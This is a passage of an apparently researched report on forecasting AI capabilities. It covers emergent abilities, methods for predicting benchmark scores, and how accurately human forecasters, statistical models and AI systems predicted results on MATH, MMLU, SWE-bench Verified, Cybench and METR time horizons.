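Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made image models appear to improve suddenly, even though the models' errors fell smoothly, by counting only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

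The formula is approximate because a model's errors are not independent. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, the score would be p and there would be no artificial jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also uses evidence from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, but this evidence is harder to interpret. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. If most of the tests use those two rules, most of the claimed abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

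For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched from multiple-choice accuracy to the Brier score, where lower is better. The smaller models may not have been learning the task, though, because a Brier score also improves when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 25% probability to the right answer and 75% to one wrong answer scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, summed over the options. A model that assigns 25% to every option gets a better score, 0.75, with the same probability on the right answer.

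Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts of measurement, not that emergence is impossible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this explanation for some cases, but point to sharp changes that other researchers have observed in continuous measures and inside models during training.

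### Why a smooth measure may not help

A hidden quantity that changes smoothly helps forecasters only if they measure it beforehand and know how it relates to the ability in question. OpenAI did this when it predicted GPT-4's programming results from small models' pass rates. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that models' loss on the correct answers improved even while their scores stayed near chance, but the researchers could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise.

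Even when forecasters predict the right quantity, a small error in it can cause a large error in the predicted score. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who predicts p = 0.90 when the true value is 0.95 predicts a score of 35% instead of 60%, so an error of 5 percentage points in p becomes an error of 25 points in the score.

It is unclear what loss to use for free-form tasks such as programming. Partial credit isn't a safe substitute, since a program that is 90% correct may not run at all.

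Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the success rate itself more finely in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts gets an estimate of 0.002%, where an ordinary test would record zero.

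They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's results from the others with

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. This is essentially OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. They fitted it once to the average over each test and once to individual questions, using the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest ones.

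| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues highlight the best of these results, an error of 0.05% of the actual value. The error for Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task that other researchers had called emergent, was 19%. The target model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the curve, and used about 2.6 times the compute, because training text grew with model size. It succeeded less than 6% of the time on every test, so the results don't show whether the method can predict the steep part of the curve. The method can't yet handle multiple-choice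 tests, where random guessing produces successes.

### Accelerated emergence

PassUntil's standard formula failed on a set of eight tasks in which models had to pick up deliberately strange patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence", so the formula would underestimate larger models. On the other three, the smallest models had no measurable success even after 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

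The need for several reasoning steps doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the standard formula, the overall success rate grows at the formula's pace or more slowly, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall rate. They suggest instead that a model may contain more than one "circuit" (a group of components that together carry out a computation) that can solve the same problem. In the invented example below, one circuit improves slowly with size and the other quickly, and the model succeeds as often as the better circuit does.

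| Relative model size | Slow circuit (c = 5, α = 0.2) | Fast circuit (c = 50, α = 1) | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | Almost 0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

A forecaster who fits the first two sizes sees only the slow circuit and predicts 13.7% for the third, but the real figure is 60.7%. To predict it correctly, the forecaster would have to know that the second circuit exists. More attempts per question would not help, because the measurements are already exact.

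The evidence for this explanation is weak. Hu and colleagues showed that a curve based on two circuits fits their data better than the standard curve, but it also has twice as many adjustable constants, and extra constants usually improve a fit.

### Thresholds and luck

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues argue that some abilities appear only when pre-training loss falls below a certain level. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and grade-school mathematics in English and Chinese), all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

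When Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, results on the two exams were still flat at first. That probability is the obvious smooth replacement for accuracy, though some other measure might have improved earlier.

Developers can predict loss well, so they could predict when a model will cross such a threshold if they knew where it was. But Du and colleagues could not have found the threshold from the 28 smaller models they also trained. These models had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens of text, and all of them scored close to chance on these four tests. Another developer also can't reuse the figure of 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

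In some cases, the threshold follows from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric won't let a model with too few layers solve it. Researchers can work out the minimum for a problem they designed themselves, but this is much harder for a task like finding a security flaw in software.

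Chance can also produce a jump. Training starts from random numbers, which researchers control with a "seed". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, performance improved smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, although everything else about the training was the same.

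Suppose successful training runs score 80% and failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average score rises steadily with size, from 16% to 40% to 64%. But if a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) that the small and medium models score zero and the large one scores 80%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

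Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above chance.

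Resetting a few layers differs from training a large model from scratch, so this result doesn't show how much luck matters in frontier models. Barez and colleagues cite a study of full training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages whatever the random seed, though some runs differed substantially. Still, one small model's failure to learn a task is weak evidence that models of that size can't learn it.

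### When larger models do worse

Extending a trend can even give the wrong direction. Models get worse at some tasks as they grow, which researchers call "inverse scaling." In one such task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth making, given the odds and the result. If someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses, the bet was still a good one. But the prompt begins with worked examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule and judge the bet by its result.

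In 2023, OpenAI cited performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect as hard to predict. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than its predecessors. GPT-4 also differed from them in more than size, so the reversal can't be attributed to scale alone.

Zhao and colleagues found one way such a dip can arise. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer training runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. OpenAI's comparison didn't include repeated training runs of each model, so it can't show whether something similar happened with hindsight neglect.

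### Attempts at early warning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed predicting new abilities by giving smaller models extra training on a task, called fine-tuning, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). As Barez and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measure how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and use the resulting curve to predict whether the ability will appear in a larger model that has not been fine-tuned on the task.

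The method uses only small models and has predicted emergence in models trained with up to four times as much compute. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so predicting four times ahead would have covered only a small part of that increase. The developer also needs to have chosen the task and collected training data for it, so the method can't predict abilities that nobody has thought of.

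Another approach is to look inside a model for signs of a coming ability while it trains. The best-understood example is grokking, in which a model masters its training problems early but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly improves. In models trained on a simple form of arithmetic, researchers found that the components that produced the general solution had been growing gradually during the apparent standstill. But they knew what to look for because they had first analysed the finished model. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for such internal warnings is also retrospective.

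In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict in advance when a model would acquire induction, the ability that lets a model that has seen "A B C" and then "A B" predict that C comes next. Before a model acquires induction, a component usually forms that looks back at the previous token. Once this component appeared, Howe predicted how many training steps later induction would follow.

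Howe first trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier. Training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but gave only 50 steps of warning. To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer.

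For the later tests, Howe fixed the rule and registered it before training the models.

| Test | Predictions that held | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, held-out runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 steps |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |
| "Trap" language, original alarm | No interval tested | 10 of 10 | Not reported |
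| "Trap" language, combined alarm | No interval tested | 0 of 10 | 1,900 steps |

The trap language was designed to break the method. Looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons in this language, so the component formed even in models that could never acquire induction, and the original alarm failed every time. An alarm that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour avoided the problem. Across all the tests, the appropriate alarm produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If those runs are treated as independent, this result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

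The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed to hold when the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, was changed. Halving it made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a rule that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step number at which the alarm goes off. This rule held in all five runs of a further registered test.

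Howe's earlier grokking experiments had more failures. A predictor tuned to give few false alarms gave no advance warning when the training method changed. On one set of runs, no predictor could keep false alarms to 5%. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a registered follow-up because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to the training.

Howe ran these experiments on a single consumer graphics card, very far from frontier scale. In public models with up to about a billion parameters, the component also appeared before induction, but each setup had only one run, so these models could not be used to test predictions for individual runs. The registrations are in Howe's own public repository, and no third party holds them.

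A frontier developer would also need to know which internal component comes before the ability it is worried about, and nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. It would need comparison runs in which the ability can't develop, and would have to recheck the alarm after changing its training methods. Even then, if the proportional rule carried over, the alarm would go off about 84% of the way to the point in training when the ability appears. That might give the developer time to pause the training run, but it would be too late to help it decide whether to start the run.

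## How well have human forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022, especially in mathematics. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much better. In a survey of 421 people, the median forecasts for four benchmarks were off by an average of 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. Forecasters may not have become more skilled, though, because the survey's respondents already expected very fast progress, and a panel of experts asked about 2026 again guessed too low. Almost all of these forecasts are about the best score any model will reach by a given date, which is easier to predict than the score of a particular model.

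### The 2021 contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score on four benchmarks in June 2022 and in each of the next three years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The other two tested vision, one with videos and the other with images altered to fool the model.

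| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The best model scored about 7% on the MATH benchmark when the contest began. The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% within the year, according to the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

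The deadline made this error look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. But the same forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025, so the result came about three years earlier than they expected.

Low pay and a restrictive interface might explain part of the miss. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide some forecasts could be. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, whose forecasts didn't have that limit. Samotsvety put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so it gave a higher score roughly a one-in-four chance even four years later.

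Extrapolating from past scores would not have helped forecasters much either, because MATH was only a few months old. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms as well as larger models.

Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did. In July 2022 he registered predictions for summer 2023, which he later graded in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were near the middle of what he expected. Two results are too few to show that he was calibrated, but he had clearly adjusted his expectations after the previous year's surprise.

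### The 2022 tournament and the Metaculus questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. It also asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups of participants assigned to the outcomes.

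| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters here, averaging 24.6% against 9.7%, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. All four misses depend on how fast language models improve at reading and reasoning, so they are not independent.

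Across all 38 resolved questions, most of them about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

A larger set of AI questions comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned 111 questions there in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

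The overestimates are less informative about AI than they seem. One measure of computing power was a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period can also depend on when conference deadlines fall.

Metaculus did only slightly better overall than a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole permitted range, and it did worse than on its other numerical questions. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts made two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many results would fall in the second range as in the first.

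### The survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked people to predict the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The table, based on Epoch AI's analysis, shows how accurate their predictions were.

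| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 85.8% |
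| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 76.5% |

RE-Bench gives 0 for the code a model starts with and 1 for a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1. On the other four benchmarks, the forecasters' median predictions were off by an average of 10.1 points. Predicting no change from the starting scores would have been off by an average of 39.9 points.

The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result. The average was about 81%, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration, but only a minority of respondents gave intervals. There were also only five results, regardless of how many people forecast each one. AI Digest raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so the OSWorld figure may not match the final score.

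The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median made after it was about 10 points too high. The nearly correct 40% comes from combining the two groups. If the survey had closed before the announcement, the result would have been another large underestimate.

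The Cybench forecasts were off partly because respondents had outdated information. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that respondents were told the best score was 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. Anthropic nevertheless reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

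Because developers liked to advertise their SWE-bench Verified scores, respondents expected them to keep optimising for the test and expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI agreed with most of this reasoning and was puzzled that scores stopped at 81%. A possible explanation is that all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

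The results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had published scores for some of the strongest models, so the best available model may have scored above 1.13. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts were graded against scores from a different test than the one respondents had been asked about.

### A statistical forecast of the same scores

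Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on three of these benchmarks for January 2026 by extending trends. Their method first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

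σ is a sigmoid from 0 to 1, and c, d, e and f are constants fitted to earlier models. The first line uses only models that set a record when they came out, because the aim is to predict the best score. The second uses all models, assuming that the best ones convert ability into benchmark scores the same way as the rest.

They tried six versions of this approach on the past scores of 38 models, fitting each version to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The version that used Elo ratings had a typical error of 9.5 points on record-setting models. A version that used a general-ability score calculated from other benchmarks had an error of 8.2, but many leading models lacked the results needed to calculate it. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they provided little evidence about forecasts a year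 ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and prompts, and 87% with the best available ones. For Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they made only one forecast, 0.73, because they had no results from highly optimised systems. The survey asked for the best score anyone had reported, so the fair comparison is with the higher figures.

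| Benchmark | Result | Survey median | Survey error | Statistical forecast | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | −7.1 | 87% | −6.1 |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | +20 | 66% | +16 |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 | +0.03 | 0.73 | +0.40 |

The survey did better overall because it was much closer on RE-Bench, while the statistical forecast was only slightly closer on the other two benchmarks. The difference on SWE-bench Verified is too small to matter, since the paper gives 87% in one passage and 85% in another.

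Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative. They fitted it mostly to models from before o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and the RE-Bench scores came from tests in which METR had made little effort to improve the models' performance. Survey respondents who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench often argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models. They could account for a change that had barely begun to show in the data, but on the other two benchmarks respondents' judgement did not improve on the trend's predictions.

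The paper also predicted that a model would first score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate but inside the interval. An interval that wide is likely to contain the actual date, but it would hardly help a developer decide when to have safeguards ready.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

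Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk level of its models in four areas during 2025. These questions are more relevant to safety than the benchmark questions, and respondents did worse on them.

| Area | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
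| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions is a very small sample, and the weapons question accounts for most of the total. Many respondents doubted that models could help experts devise new kinds of weapon. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving people with basic training meaningful help in making a weapon, and respondents underestimated how soon a model would do that. Surveys of biology experts have found a similar error.

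The grade also depends on AI Digest's disputable decision to count the weapons question as a yes. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, removing persuasion and redefining the weapons category, and AI Digest at first expected to declare the weapons question void too. Respondents did worse than a coin toss with the question included, but without it they would have beaten one, with a respectable average Brier score of 0.14.

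The survey's largest error was its median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to superhuman ability within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its authors compare the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened, and estimate that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

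The clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Extending the recent trend would have led to a similar mistake. A commenter on wingspan (2025), *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, noted that successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had gained about 3.5 points a month, a rate that would have brought the score to 83% by the end of August. The best score was still below 83% in December.

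The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors had a good reason to average by category, but they chose this method after seeing the results.

Their time-horizon prediction has two scores because the graph they published contained an error. Progress went at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model should have produced. The first score applies to the forecast readers saw, while the second is better evidence about the model behind it.

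### Forecasts for 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

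On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's median forecast, and a time horizon about 10% longer would pass the experts' median of 3.4 hours. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. Time horizons had grown at roughly that rate since 2019, but faster more recently. The experts' median therefore looks like a continuation of the older, slower trend, although some experts may have reached their forecasts in another way.

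The same panel made a larger error in an earlier survey, which asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score can't fall below that, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by at least 19 points.

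The direction of Cotra's forecasting errors changed quickly. She came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of just under five hours at 50% success, she predicted that the longest such horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

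Weeks after Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours, though no result has yet tested the new guess. The interval around METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By the end of the year, it may be impossible to tell whether 24 or 100 hours was closer.

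AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and accepted forecasts until 25 January. The forecasts can't be scored yet because they are for 31 December. One question is about how fast METR's time horizons double, and the prediction market Manifold has a matching question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*. In one snapshot, traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months, which is far faster than the expert panel's median implies.

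### Did forecasters improve?

Errors in points are a poor guide to whether forecasters improved, because scores rose much more on some benchmarks than on others. The predicted rise as a percentage of the actual rise is easier to compare. A figure of 100% means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher figure means it was too high.

| Forecast | Expected rise (points) | Actual rise (points) | Share expected |
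|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 contest | 5.8 | 43.4 | 13% |
| MMLU, 2021 contest | 13.1 | 23.5 | 56% |
| Cybench, 2025 survey | 27 | 47 | 57% |
| OSWorld, 2025 survey | 35.5 | 48.1 | 74% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 survey | 38 | 38.7 | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 survey | 33 | 25.9 | 127% |

The 2025 forecasts were more accurate than the 2021 forecasts, but only modestly so if MATH is excluded. The 2021 contestants predicted MMLU scores about as well as the 2025 respondents predicted Cybench scores. The 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath would also look much worse if the survey had closed before OpenAI announced o3.

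The two sets of forecasts came from different groups of people. Hypermind's contestants were professional forecasters who usually worked on subjects such as geopolitics. AI Digest's respondents were AI enthusiasts who volunteered, and nearly three-quarters had worked or studied in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also includes AI experts, but the institute chose its members instead of taking volunteers. The panel still guessed far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. If forecasters in general had learned from the surprises of 2022, it should have done better.

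Forecasters who expected faster progress were not always more accurate. Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents but were slightly less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI 2027* forecast a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than the survey did, and was less accurate. The survey's median forecast may have done well partly because 2025 happened to suit what its respondents believed about AI progress.

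The questions also changed, because forecasters in 2021 were predicting scores on a benchmark with almost no history, just before a large jump. By the end of 2024, developers were releasing models more often and reporting scores on the same few tests, so respondents had more recent results to extrapolate from. They did worst where their information was out of date, as on Cybench, or where a new kind of model was about to arrive, as on FrontierMath before o3. A forecaster in either situation today has little reason to expect a smaller error than forecasters made in 2021.

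Forecasters have also overestimated progress outside the most popular tests. They did so for the altered images in Steinhardt's contest, and Cotra points to a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. Underestimation is more common on language-model benchmarks, but raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse.

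### The best score and the score of one model

Forecasting the best score at a given date is easier than forecasting a single model's score, partly because the best score is the maximum of many attempts. One disappointing model barely affects the maximum, because another developer's model probably did well. Suppose five developers each release a model, and the models' scores on a test are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An 80% interval for any one model's score runs from 47 to 73, while the interval for the best of the five runs from 63 to 80, which is about a third narrower.

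Real models are less independent than this because developers use similar methods and chips. If all five scores moved together, the best score would be as hard to predict as any single one.

The best score on an unchanged test can't fall, but a new model can score below the current record. The blogger akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, listed METR's time horizons for two models released on 5 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours, which METR later estimated at about 12, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had one of 6.5 hours, slightly less than the older GPT-5.2's 6.6. Someone who had correctly predicted a new record that month could still have been wrong by a factor of two about GPT-5.3-Codex, although some of the difference may be measurement noise.

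Elicitation also matters more when forecasting a single model's score than when forecasting the record. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple setup, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. A record reflects the most successful setup anyone has published, but to predict a particular model's score, a forecaster has to know who will test it and how hard they will try to get a high score.

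Pimpale and colleagues' backtests offer only weak evidence that record-setting models are easier to predict. When they predicted scores directly from release dates, the typical error was 14.6 points for all models and 12.5 for record-setting ones. When they used training compute instead, record-setting models were harder to predict, with a typical error of 11.9 points compared with 10.2 for all models. Both tests included few record-setting models, and records were defined differently in each, by release date in the first and by amount of training compute in the second.

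A forecast of the best score can still give the developer of a particular model an upper bound on that model's chance of exceeding a given score. If there is only a 10% chance that any model will exceed 80% by a certain date, the chance that the developer's model will do so is at most 10%. The developer doesn't need to know anything about its own model to use this bound, but the bound is only as accurate as the forecast. The median respondent in the 2025 survey put the best Cybench score 20 points too low.

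A forecast that some model will probably pass a dangerous level doesn't identify which one, so a developer can't assume that it will be a competitor's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how a forecaster might use surprising results from individual models. Its author found that two models performed well above expectations, but treated this as only modest evidence of faster progress because some models are bound to be large jumps. The author revised the forecast when those two models' successors also beat expectations.

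## Do AI systems predict results better than people do?

AI systems predicted AI research results better than people did in two small comparisons. Neither involved predicting the scores of a new, untested model. On general questions about world events, the best AI systems now roughly match expert forecasters. When GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions, it missed by 14 to 15 points on average. With errors that large, a prediction can support a claim that a model will stay below a threshold only if the predicted score is far below it.

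### Predicting a score from a description

Park and colleagues studied whether researchers could learn how hard a benchmark will be before building it, which they call anticipatory evaluation. They gave a language model a description of the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule and the prompting, but none of the questions, and had it predict a score from 0 to 100.

One study used 2,290 results from published papers. The forecasting models worked from descriptions written by another model, which left out the benchmark's name and all results. Every score came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the study tested predictions of how familiar models would score on new tests. GPT-5, the most accurate forecaster, is newer than both and was presumably trained on a lot of text about them. Evaluators of a new model instead have to predict how an unfamiliar model will score on a familiar test.

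One benchmark, for example, consisted of word puzzles from a radio show. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the puzzles meant for live callers and 14% of the harder ones that listeners get a week to solve. The real scores were 65% and 6%. GPT-5 correctly predicted a large drop, but its second prediction was more than double the real score.

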